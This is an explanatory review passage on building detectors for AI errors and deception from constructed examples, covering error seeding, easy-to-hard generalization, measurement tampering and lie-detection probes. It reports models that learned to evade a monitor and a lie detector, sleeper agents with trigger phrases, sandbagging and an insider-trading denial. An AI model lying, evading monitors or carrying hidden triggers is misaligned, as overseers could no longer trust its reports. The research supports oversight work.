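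The gain of 10.7 points mixes transfer to natural vulnerabilities with ordinary improvement on constructed ones, because BenchVul also contains artificial examples. Where the team couldn't find 50 real cases of a vulnerability type, it used the same method to fill the gap. The training and test sets shared no examples, but the model could still have learned how the agents tend to write vulnerable code.

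### The right errors in the wrong places

When training on planted errors transfers poorly to natural ones, constructors usually try to make the planted errors more natural. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) made planted errors about as close to natural ones as possible. They wanted small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes when multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles.

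A program made each example by replacing one step of a correct worked solution with a wrong one, then adding an admission of the mistake and the correct step. One solution in five contained one to four such errors. Training rewarded the models for producing the admission and the correction, but not the error.

The planted multiplication errors imitated mistakes these models make, like forgetting to carry a digit. To check the match, Wu and colleagues collected 100 natural errors from each of three models and, for each one, drew 10,000 planted errors at the same step. Those draws included the exact natural error in 95 to 99 percent of cases. For 70 of the 100 errors from one model, Qwen2.5, the program that planted errors produced that exact error more than 15 percent of the time.

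They then gave each model a solution that stopped just after an error and checked whether its output acknowledged the error. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and task | Recognised planted errors | Recognised natural errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognising an error often didn't lead to correcting it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99 percent of planted multiplication errors but 40 percent of natural ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the result.

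The natural errors came from models that had trained only on correct solutions but started from the same base model, which suggests an explanation. A program plants errors at random steps, most of which the model could have done correctly, so the model can detect that the written step differs from its own answer. Natural errors occur at steps where the model tends to go wrong, so the written step may match the one the model would have produced. The repeated wrong steps fit this explanation, though Wu and colleagues didn't test it directly. They also conclude that the model lacks training on errors that depend on context.

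If the explanation is right, the problem is worst when models check their own work or that of close relatives. A detector with different weaknesses might recognise many of the natural errors that Qwen2.5 overlooked. The study also tested only small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on toy problems. But the result undermines the idea that a constructor only has to reproduce the errors that occur naturally. The location of an error matters too, and natural errors don't occur at random locations.

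### Bugs copied from real repairs

The successes mostly involve constructors that learned from natural failures. One way to do this is to reverse programmers' bug fixes. A fix turns faulty code into correct code, so its reverse is an example of how correct code goes wrong. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a 9-billion-parameter model on these reversed fixes so that it can introduce similar bugs into other files. A variant first describes the intended bug in words and then writes the code.

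*Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) also trained a model to imitate real corruptions. Four small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, got better at fixing bugs after training on the corrupted code it produced. As with the accidental bugs that Sonwane and colleagues collected, the gains are in repair. A repair model is given code that is already known to be wrong, while a detector has to determine whether code has a bug, and most of the code it checks will be fine.

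In *BugScope*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test a system that uses real bug reports and mutated examples to write guidelines for a language model, which then audits code. It found 29 of 33 real bugs from 21 open-source projects, and 86 percent of its warnings were correct. On larger projects, including the Linux kernel, it found 184 previously unreported bugs, of which developers had fixed 78 and confirmed another 7.

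This is much better than the 2022 detectors managed, though the bugs were different and the language models were far stronger. The system began with real examples of each pattern it was looking for, so it is evidence that a few natural failures and some constructed variations can work well together, but it doesn't show that constructed examples alone would have been enough.

Other researchers test realism by asking people to tell planted bugs from natural ones. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced Python programmers were right in 55 percent of 377 verdicts. They recognised 65 percent of the real bugs and 45 percent of the synthetic ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the difference.

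These results rule out the crudest kinds of artificiality. But a detector can use clues that people overlook, such as the abrupt changes of style that *Beyond Single Bugs* warns may surround an injected vulnerability. People would probably also have judged Wu and colleagues' planted carrying errors natural.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Researchers also use planted flaws to estimate how many natural flaws a reviewer has missed. Gerald Weinberg suggested in 1970 that a system could secretly add bugs to a program and record how quickly the programmer found them. He took the idea from an air-defence system that showed its radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert. He mainly wanted to train and motivate programmers, and he admitted that real bugs were harder to imitate than real aircraft. Harlan Mills of IBM soon turned this practice, known as error seeding, into a way of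 estimating how many bugs remain.

Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in a program. Reviewers who don't know about them find 80, along with 40 natural flaws. If reviewers find 80 percent of natural flaws too, the natural total is

40 / 0.8 = 50,

and 10 are still hidden. Everything depends on that "if". The table shows what the same review would mean if natural flaws were harder to find than planted ones.

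| Share of natural flaws that reviewers really find | Natural flaws in total | Still hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50 | 10 |
| 40% | 100 | 60 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 |
| 10% | 400 | 360 |

The reviewers' results are identical in every row. In general, the estimated total is too low by a factor equal to the planted catch rate divided by the natural catch rate. Planting 10,000 flaws instead of 100 would measure the planted catch rate more precisely but would not reduce this error.

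Detection rates for planted and natural errors are sometimes close, as they were for mutants and real faults in Space, a European Space Agency computer program. Using mutants to estimate the number of real faults in Space would have given about 39, and the actual number was 38.

In the Sudoku case, the estimate would be far too low. Suppose 100 solutions each contain one natural error and Qwen2.5 recognises 8 of the errors. If you divided 8 by its 94 percent catch rate on planted errors, you would estimate 8.5 natural errors in total and conclude that the model had found nearly all of them, when it had missed 92.

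A seeding estimate can also be too high, because constructors can make flaws that are unusually hard to find. *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (Ibrahimzada, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does this on purpose. Detectors based on transformers give more weight to some parts of a program than to others. The tool measures these weights, uses a language model to plant bugs only in the statements with the least weight, and discards any bug that changes the pattern of weights. The detectors' miss rate was up to 40.53 percent higher for these bugs than for bugs from two other tools. A repair model fixed 28 percent of them, compared with 36 and 49 percent of the other tools' bugs. If planted flaws from three tools give different catch rates, at most one of those rates can equal the rate for natural flaws.

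Testers could try to plant each type of flaw in its natural proportion, but some types are hard to produce on request. In *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, Yang and Li (2026) asked GPT-5 to write wrong answers to 20 university-level problems, imitating five kinds of student error. In this small pilot, where an author judged the answers, GPT-5 failed to produce the requested kind in 18 of 100 attempts. Ten of those failures were among the 20 attempts at "structural blindness", where a student fails to see how the parts of a problem fit together. When GPT-5 judged instead, it reported mismatches of only 8 percent overall and 20 percent for structural blindness, so an automatic filter might have missed many of the mismatches. A seeded set made this way would probably have too few conceptual errors and too many of the others, while its labels would record the intended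 mixture rather than the actual one.

### How many natural examples are enough?

Developers need fewer natural flaws to measure the mismatch than to correct it. Suppose a detector catches 20 percent of natural flaws, and developers have 50 natural flaws that they found without its help. Their estimate of the catch rate will usually fall between about 9 and 31 percent. That is enough to show that an 80 percent catch rate on planted flaws is misleading, but too imprecise to show how many natural flaws remain. If the detector has found 40, their estimate of the total could be anywhere from about 130 to 440. With 400 natural flaws to test on, the catch rate estimate will usually fall between 16 and 24 percent, which puts the total at about 170 to 250.

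Correcting a detector seems to take hundreds of examples, at least for narrow tasks. He and colleagues used between 469 and 872 real bugs of each kind. Alfarano and colleagues made up most of their model's shortfall on barrier functions with 300 solved examples. These figures are not a general rule, because each kind of bug was simple. A broad failure such as "misleading advice" could need hundreds of examples for each of its many forms.

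With enough natural examples, constructed ones may stop being useful. Ben-David and colleagues derived a threshold of *C*/*A*² from a version of their bound that covers training on both collections, where *C* measures how flexible the classifier is and *A* measures how different the collections are, including λ. With values close to those in their review experiment, the threshold is 1,601/0.715², or about 3,130 target examples. Beyond that, adding any number of source examples makes the guarantee worse. The calculation was for a simple linear classifier, so this number doesn't apply to a large language model. But the formula explains why constructed data helps most when natural data is scarce, and why poorly matched constructed data becomes useless sooner.

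Collecting even 50 natural examples can take a lot of work. He and colleagues cite an estimate of about 2,000 correct programs for every buggy one. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen programs to find 50 bugs, and they would have to recognise every bug they came to. Collecting bugs that people have already reported takes less work, but then the catch rate is measured only on bugs that people notice.

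Developers who have no natural examples can still learn something from the detector's warnings if someone can check them. Guo and colleagues could confirm bugs in the Linux kernel that nobody had labelled in advance. Checking warnings measures precision but not recall, because missed flaws produce no warnings.

Developers could also train a detector on flaws from four constructors and test it on flaws from a fifth. If it did badly, they would have good reason to expect it to do badly on natural flaws too. A good result would be weaker evidence that it can find natural flaws, because all five constructors might plant errors at steps where the detector easily finds them, or there might be an attack that none of them can think of.

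When nobody can confirm whether a warning is correct, developers can't measure even the detector's precision. They would have a catch rate for planted flaws but no measured rate for natural ones to compare it with, so they couldn't tell which row of the seeding table applied.

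## Does training on easy labelled cases carry over to errors humans cannot judge?

People can train a detector on easy errors that they can label, and hope that it also finds harder ones, even where nobody can confirm its warnings. *Easy-to-hard generalization* is how well a model trained on easy cases does on harder cases of the same task. For example, a detector that had learned to find invalid steps in school algebra might also find them in a proof that no referee can follow. Such generalization is the main hope for catching superhuman errors, because nobody would have to produce or recognise one.

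Easy labels can come from planting errors or from judging finished work. Most experiments so far have used judged labels or answer keys, but whatever the source, the detector is trained on easy cases and must then work on harder ones.

### Weak teachers and easy lessons

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a weak AI model in place of a human supervisor. The weak model labelled a set of examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trained on those labels. The strong model was usually more accurate than the weak one.

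Their measure, *performance gap recovered*, combines three accuracy scores. Suppose the weak model scores 60 percent, and the strong model would score 90 percent after training on correct labels. After training on the weak model's labels, it scores 75 percent. Then

(75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5,

so the weak labels recovered half the gap.

But the strong model might have done well without training. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) therefore measure the gap from the strong model's score before training instead of the weak model's score. If the strong model already scored 70 percent, the same weak labels recovered only (75 − 70) / (90 − 70), or a quarter of the gap.

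Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on hard questions after giving it easy examples with correct answers, the same number of hard examples, or none. For instance, when the test questions were college-level science and mathematics, the easy examples came from high school. Across four collections of questions and several measures of difficulty, easy examples usually gave 70 to 100 percent of the improvement that hard examples gave over no examples.

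The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74 percent of the gain and third-grade examples 57 percent. These figures are surprisingly high for prompts with only ten examples, since ten third-grade science questions can't teach college physics. Hase and colleagues think the examples brought out knowledge the model already had, though they couldn't rule out that it had seen some of the test questions during its original training. Their results are therefore encouraging mainly for errors that a detector already has the knowledge to recognise.

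Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, came closer to testing detectors, because they compared models that write solutions with models that judge them. They trained both kinds of model on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. To test a judge, they had a model write many solutions to each problem and took a vote on the final answer, weighting each solution by the judge's score. The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on levels 4 and 5 than on the easier levels. They conclude that judging carries over to hard problems better than solving does.

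The researchers found a similar result in programming. For each harder problem, a judge trained on introductory problems chose the program it rated best out of 16. Compared with writing a single program, this raised the number of problems solved fully correctly from 10 to 32 out of 300 at interview level, and from 0 to 3 out of 100 at competition level.

However, choosing among candidates is easier for a judge than finding an error. A judge that scores sound solutions slightly higher on average can improve a vote even if it misses most errors. Sun and colleagues mainly measured the results of such votes, not accuracy on individual steps. When they used judges' scores as rewards to train a model that writes solutions, most of the gain was on easy problems. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 44.1 to 53.8 percent on levels 1 to 3, but only from 14.9 to 16.0 percent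 on the harder levels 4 and 5, a gain of about three problems out of roughly 260.

Sun and colleagues also decided against reporting a "gap recovered", because some of their models trained on easy problems beat models trained on problems of every difficulty level, which therefore couldn't serve as a ceiling.

### Hard for whom?

A later study reached a less hopeful conclusion. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions by how well models had done on them, without using human opinions of difficulty. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 models to each of six sets of questions and applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, chosen so that the model's chance of answering correctly is as close as possible to

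1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is two units higher, its chance is 88 percent.

Kordi and colleagues divided each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one group, tested it on the other nine, and compared its scores with those before training. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference grew, and some models eventually did worse than before. Transfer from hard to easy was limited too. On BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, training on the hardest groups made a model worse at the easiest ones.

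Kordi and colleagues argue that earlier studies may have overestimated transfer because people and models find different questions hard. On MATH, the number of reasoning steps in a solution was almost unrelated to how hard models found the problem (correlation −0.08). On MMLU-Pro, a set of questions from many academic subjects, questions with longer answers were slightly easier for models. A training set that people consider easy may therefore contain many questions that models find hard, which reduces how far the model has to generalize.

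This probably explains part of the disagreement. But Llama-2 answered fewer questions correctly as the human measures of difficulty rose, so those measures had some bearing on difficulty for models. Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' performance and still found strong transfer. The studies differed in several other ways.

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
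| Measure of difficulty | Mostly human, such as school grade | Performance of thousands of models |
| Levels compared | Easy and hard, usually with a middle band between them | Ten equal groups |
| Main model | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 14 billion parameters |
| Training | Eight or ten examples in a prompt, or 160 training examples | Adjusting the whole model on one group |
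| Sign of good transfer | Easy examples help almost as much as hard ones | The model beats its own score before training |

How a study measures transfer could matter as much as how it defines difficulty. Suppose a model scores 80 percent before training and 82 percent after training on either easy or hard examples. Easy examples then recover 100 percent of the gain from hard ones, but that gain is only 2 points. So two findings on ARC, a set of school science questions, don't contradict each other. Hase and colleagues found that easy examples in a prompt worked as well as hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues found that training on any group brought almost no gain.

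Difficulty for humans determines which cases get labels, and difficulty for models affects whether the detector can handle the rest. Every human reader might miss an invalid step in 4,000 pages of routine algebra because of the length, but a model might find it easily, so training on short examples could work well. If a step fails for a reason that neither people nor models understand, the results from Kordi and colleagues are a reason to doubt that training on easy examples would be enough.

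### The same problem in another form

The cases that people can label may also look different from the ones that matter. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, tested the effect of such differences separately from difficulty, using planning problems written in ordinary language, as graphs of steps and dependencies, and as code. For example, if a cook boils water for 10 minutes while someone else chops vegetables for 15, and the dish then needs 20 minutes on the stove, the shortest possible time is 35 minutes.

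They trained small models on 802 of the simpler problems. With every training method except the most basic one, the models also improved on harder problems in the same form. But when they trained on one form and tested on another, the models often improved almost not at all and sometimes got worse. One model trained only on graphs responded to problems in ordinary language by adding up all the times, which would give 45 minutes for the dish.

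This is a concern for training detectors where labels are easy to get. Proof checkers can label any number of formal proofs, but a detector trained on those might miss the same error in ordinary mathematical prose. The evidence is indirect because the models were solving problems rather than detecting errors. They also had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger models did reasonably well on the planning task without special training.

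Adding some training in the form used in the test also helped a great deal. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2 percent of the problems in ordinary language. It solved 69.8 percent after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone, and 43.1 percent when the order was reversed. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model first learned the procedure from graphs and then how to apply it to language. A constructor could similarly follow a large set of formal examples with easy ones written in prose.

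### Two rules that fit every label

Even if a detector scores well on harder cases, we can't tell from those scores which rule it has learned. In Christiano and colleagues' vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer on every case that people label correctly. The same problem arises in ordinary accounting.

Suppose an AI model tracks a company's deliveries, and developers train a detector that reads the model's internal activity to flag payments for goods that never arrived. Auditors label each payment by checking for a signed delivery note. The table compares a detector that reports whether the goods arrived with one that reports whether an auditor would conclude that they did.

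| Invoice | Did the goods arrive? | Is there a signed note? | Report what is true | Report what an auditor would conclude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary delivery, in training | Yes | Yes | Sound | Sound |
| Missing delivery, in training | No | No | Flawed | Flawed |
| Forged note, after training | No | Yes, but forged | Flawed | Sound |

Both rules get every training invoice right, so no number of similar invoices would distinguish them. Adding forgeries would help only if the auditors recognised them. Any that fooled the auditors would be labelled "sound" and would favour imitation, as mislabelled thefts do in the vault.

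Developers could leave out every invoice that might have fooled the auditors, so that fewer labels are wrong. This is a reason to prefer easy training cases even when people are willing to label hard ones. When Hase and colleagues simulated labelling errors, training on easy examples with 10 percent of labels wrong produced better results on hard questions than training on hard examples with 20 percent wrong.

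Training might favour the truthful rule anyway. The model has to keep track of whether the goods arrived to predict next week's stock, so the detector may only need to read that information. To imitate an auditor, the detector would also have to work out which documents the auditor would see and how the auditor would interpret them. If training tends to find the simpler rule, it may find the truthful one.

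Christiano and colleagues considered this idea and objected that imitation could be simpler. A model might represent the world in concepts very unlike human ones, so translating its knowledge into a plain answer could be complicated. Predicting what people would say might be easier, especially for a language model trained on a great deal of human writing. Which rule is simpler probably depends on the model and the question.

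Hase and colleagues suggest another reason for optimism. Language models may represent internally whether a statement is true, in a way that works across subjects and levels of difficulty, and a few easy examples may encourage them to use that representation. This would explain why third-grade examples helped with college questions, since a model that had learned to answer as a third-grader would presumably have done badly on them. But experts know the answers to those questions, so a model that reported experts' conclusions would have scored as well as one that reported the truth.

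Developers could also ask the detector related questions and check that its answers fit together. For example, if the goods arrived, the company should have more stock. But an auditor fooled by a forged delivery note would also expect more stock, so a detector that imitates the auditor could give consistent answers that are all wrong. Counting the stock would expose the forgery, unless someone had falsified the count too.

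None of this shows that training will produce the wrong rule. Developers who don't need a worst-case guarantee can test how often a method works on problems whose answers they know.

### Experts who keep the answers

In one kind of test, researchers keep experts' correct labels out of training. Non-experts or a weaker model supervise the detector as well as they can, and the researchers then use the experts' labels to measure its performance on cases its supervisors couldn't judge.

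*FindTheFlaws* contains material for such tests, including the exam questions and corrupted solutions described earlier. For another part of the dataset, Recchia and colleagues had two language models argue for both answers to 113 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. Specialists then marked flawed sentences in the arguments. Researchers could train a detector on arguments that non-specialists can follow and test it on those about Lojban, which hardly any supervisor would know.

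Recchia and colleagues tested existing models instead of training new detectors. The table shows how often the best model and human experts correctly explained what was wrong with flawed work.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code with the right verdict but bad reasoning | 40% | 26% |
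| Legal arguments | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban arguments | 87% | 87% |
| Surgical arguments | 82% | 85% |

The low human scores don't mean the labels are mostly wrong. For the medical exam questions, the score comes from a single clinician, while the correct labels combine several clinicians' opinions. A language model also judged whether two explanations described the same error, and it may have been biased toward some writing styles. But these tests only work if the experts have knowledge the model lacks, and by 2025 the best models already did as well as individual experts on much of this material. Recchia and colleagues point out that researchers can still use weaker models as supervisors and test subjects. The results would then provide less evidence about the strongest detectors.

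A test should also check whether a detector can identify the error. On graduate-level science solutions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but worse at identifying the flaw. A detector trained on easy cases could likewise flag flawed solutions because of features that merely correlate with errors, and its verdicts might become unreliable where that correlation no longer holds.

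Other benchmarks imitate the vault more directly. *Measurement tampering* means making instruments show a good outcome that didn't happen. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets whose examples come with several measurements of an outcome. Only easy cases have trusted labels for training. The detector is then given harder cases where every measurement is good and must decide whether the outcome was really good.

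Suppose 40 of 100 such cases involve tampering. A detector that relied only on the measurements would fit all the easy cases but accept all 100 hard ones. If another detector rejected 30 of the tampered cases and only 3 of the 60 genuine ones, it must have learned something beyond the measurements. Roger and colleagues found methods that beat simple baselines on most of their collections, but none solved the problem completely.

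### Errors beyond every expert

These tests can show that a detector hasn't merely copied the people who supervised it. They can't distinguish a detector that reports the truth from one that reports what the best experts would conclude, because the answer key consists of the experts' conclusions or the benchmark makers' records. The two detectors would differ only on errors missing from the key.

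Language models also learn from what experts write. A model may recognise a mistake in college physics because dozens of textbooks explain it, even if its supervisors have never read one. No textbook explains an error that nobody has understood, so detectors may do better on hidden expert answers than on superhuman errors. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can answer, such as unsolved scientific questions.

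Future detectors will be more capable than the models in these studies, which could help. Hase and colleagues compared Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and found that easy examples recovered nearly all of the gain at every size. This is mild evidence that transfer doesn't break down as models grow. But all three models were tested on the same questions, and people could answer every one of them.

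Researchers could get somewhat further by testing a detector on claims that experts once accepted and later found to be wrong. The detector's training data would have to end before anyone discovered the errors, so the test would cover errors that no expert could identify at that time. But people eventually came to understand all of these errors, and errors that people never understand might be harder to detect.

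## Can constructed examples teach a detector to recognise deception?

Suppose an AI agent runs 12 of a program's 40 tests and reports that it ran them all. A constructor can write this example in a minute and be certain that the report is false. But the report is a lie only if the agent believed it was false, and it is strategic deception only if the agent made it to mislead someone. The agent might instead have lost count, or learned to end every job with the same sentence, and the report would read the same in each case.

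Deception is the hardest case for labels built by construction, because a constructor can write the words of a lie without producing the belief or intention behind them. The problem is worst for probes, because constructors often give a model a lie that somebody else wrote. The probe then measures the model's activity as it processes a lie, which may differ from its activity when it tells one.

### False statements that may not be lies

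Smith and colleagues describe three ways to mislabel deception, one of which is to mistake a habit for a strategy. They discuss an experiment that used rewards to train a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The rewards favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which evaded the monitor. It may have chosen this wording to hide what it was doing, or it may only have picked up a habit of criticising some applicants. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, because the task was so narrow. To find out, researchers would have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changed. For example, a model that was hiding something might mention nationality again if it learned that the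 monitor was off.

Role-play causes a different mistake. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after an incident that nobody else knows about. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told him they were, which MASK's rules count as dishonest. But it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its voice steady, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like this one, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, without trying to mislead anyone.

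A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Since Gemini normally says that Google made it, a constructor might label "I am Qwen" as a lie. But Gemini kept to the claim under questioning unless they gave it convincing evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. It responded differently when told to *pretend* to be Qwen. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make the statement an honest mistake.

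Smith and colleagues also consider five ways around these problems, and think each is worth pursuing but doubt that any is enough. Constructors could label known falsehoods instead of deception, take labels from a model's written reasoning, train a model to hold a belief and hide it, study deception in ordinary use, or hope that detectors trained on simple cases will generalise.

### Labelling falsehoods instead of intent

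A constructor can ignore intent and label whether a model says something it believes is false. The agent that claimed to have run 40 tests would then count, whatever its motive, if it knew it had run only 12. Knowingly false statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a detector that recognised them would still catch many deceptive replies.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, constructed about 65,000 pairs of replies. In one example, a prompt tells the model that an app has recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief then asks whether anything unusual has happened. One reply describes the incident and the other denies it. Cundy and Gleave call a reply deceptive if it directly contradicts information in the conversation, so anyone can check the label by reading the prompt.

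Smith and colleagues point out that the same three problems can still affect these labels. A model that has learned to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may have no view about whether they are false. It is unclear whether a line of fiction is a falsehood. And a prompt that persuades Gemini it is Qwen might persuade another model of something else. This approach also leaves out misleading statements that are true. For example, an agent that ran 12 tests could mislead by accurately saying "I ran the tests and saw no failures".

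Cundy and Gleave also found that a detector can fail when developers use it in training. They trained models with a detector that helped label replies, in a setting where an undetected lie earned more reward than the truth. Some models learned to evade the detector and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Others became honest, especially when the detector caught a larger share of lies or when training penalised the model more for drifting from its original behaviour. Correct labels in the constructed set can't prevent this evasion, because the set doesn't include the lies the model learns to tell.

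### Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether a detector trained on simple cases works on strategic deception, because the test would need examples known to be strategic deception. They don't claim that the detector will fail. Developers would want the results of such a test before they paused a deployment because of a detector's warning.

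Researchers have instead tested whether detectors carry over from simple staged cases to more elaborate ones. The best-known probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model receives the same simple factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal values, learns to tell which instruction the model received. It reads only the values from before the statement's last few words, so it might stop at "The blue whale is the", before the sentence becomes true or false.

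The label is certain, but it records only which instruction the model was given. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on richer scenarios to see whether it had learned anything about deception. In one, the model plays a trading bot that receives an insider tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The transcript shows whether a denial is false, but not whether the model was trying to fool a boss it believed was real or playing the part of a dishonest trader.

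Researchers usually score such probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive reply higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported scores above 0.96 on insider trading and deliberate underperformance in tests.

A probe used as an alarm also needs a threshold. On a role-playing test, the probe reportedly caught 96 percent of the lies with a threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reproduced this figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold using scores for individual words and word fragments instead of each reply's average score. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 percent. That is still impressive for a probe trained on simple facts, but it would miss about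 one lie in four.

Transfer was much worse on other tests. Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and found an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which prompts told the model to lie, but 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts. On those questions, the probe usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than deceptive ones. MASK's labels come from comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked separately for its belief, so they depend on the belief staying the same.

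Natarajan and colleagues also trained separate probes on part of each dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The model's activity therefore differed between replies labelled honest and deceptive, but the probe trained on the two instructions hadn't learned that difference. Probes trained on a dataset can also learn its quirks, so the high scores don't prove that these probes detected deception.

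The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. For each dataset, some wording aimed at a particular type of deception beat the standard one, and using the best such wording for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. But Natarajan and colleagues chose the best wordings after seeing the test results. Their experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could choose a good wording beforehand if they knew what type of deception to expect, which is hard to know when the deception is unfamiliar.

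There may also be no single internal sign of deception for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece reveals a threat from another. An opponent can recognise the pattern, but the program may have no component that represents discovered attacks. Each move could come from a separate search. If different kinds of lies came from unrelated processes, training a probe on one kind would do little to help it detect the others.

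### What else differs between the examples

A probe can also score well on constructed training examples by detecting which instruction the model received rather than whether it lied. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that made no claim about the matter in question, so they could not be lies under either instruction. Probes still distinguished the two instructions.

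*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses in eight earlier probes, tested on 8,916 answers from three models. The models answered factual questions once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' false answers. They did especially badly when the true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so that the prompt no longer revealed which answers were false.

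Von Klinski and colleagues tested what the probes were tracking by building examples in which truth conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. In one set, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. One reply is "(13)", which is correct but breaks the format, and the other is "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that has learned to associate honesty with obedience will score "[11]" as more honest. In another set, earlier examples reward false answers, so the model comes to predict a false answer. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests of this kind.

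The team then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, with added examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated the characters' false answers from true ones better than any earlier probe. As with planted SAT problems, constructors can remove a misleading clue once they know about it, but others may remain.

When a model plays a flat-earther, Von Klinski and colleagues count its answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. They choose this definition because the user sees the same false information whatever the cause. Smith and colleagues would ask whether anyone was being deceived. A probe that does not flag the flat-earther's answer therefore fails Von Klinski and colleagues' test, but may still be correct as a detector of intent. More data can't settle this disagreement, so constructors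 have to decide which behaviour they want from the probe before labelling examples.

### Models trained to lie

Training a model to deceive might avoid the ambiguity of prompts. Researchers call a model with a deliberately trained fault a *model organism*. One example is the sleeper agent, which behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase. Its trainers know the trigger, so they know when to expect the bad behaviour. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that simple probes could catch sleeper agents. But Smith and colleagues doubt that this behaviour is strategic, since the model may have learned only a reflex. A probe's success would then show only that it can detect a trained reflex.

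Training changes a model's behaviour but may not change its beliefs. Researchers can try to give a model a belief by training it on invented documents that treat a claim as true, but Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails, especially when the claim is implausible. If researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer confirm that it holds the belief by asking it.

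Liars' Bench (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) includes both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, two established kinds of detector did little better than chance in many of its settings. But some of the labels are doubtful. In one setting, a model answers a question about hazardous science correctly when the wording is harmless but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose, and the benchmark labels the incorrect answer a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for one model's samples, it disagreed with the key on 34 percent of the samples labelled as lies and 13 percent of the samples labelled honest. The checking model may have made mistakes too, but some of the supposed lies were probably correct answers.

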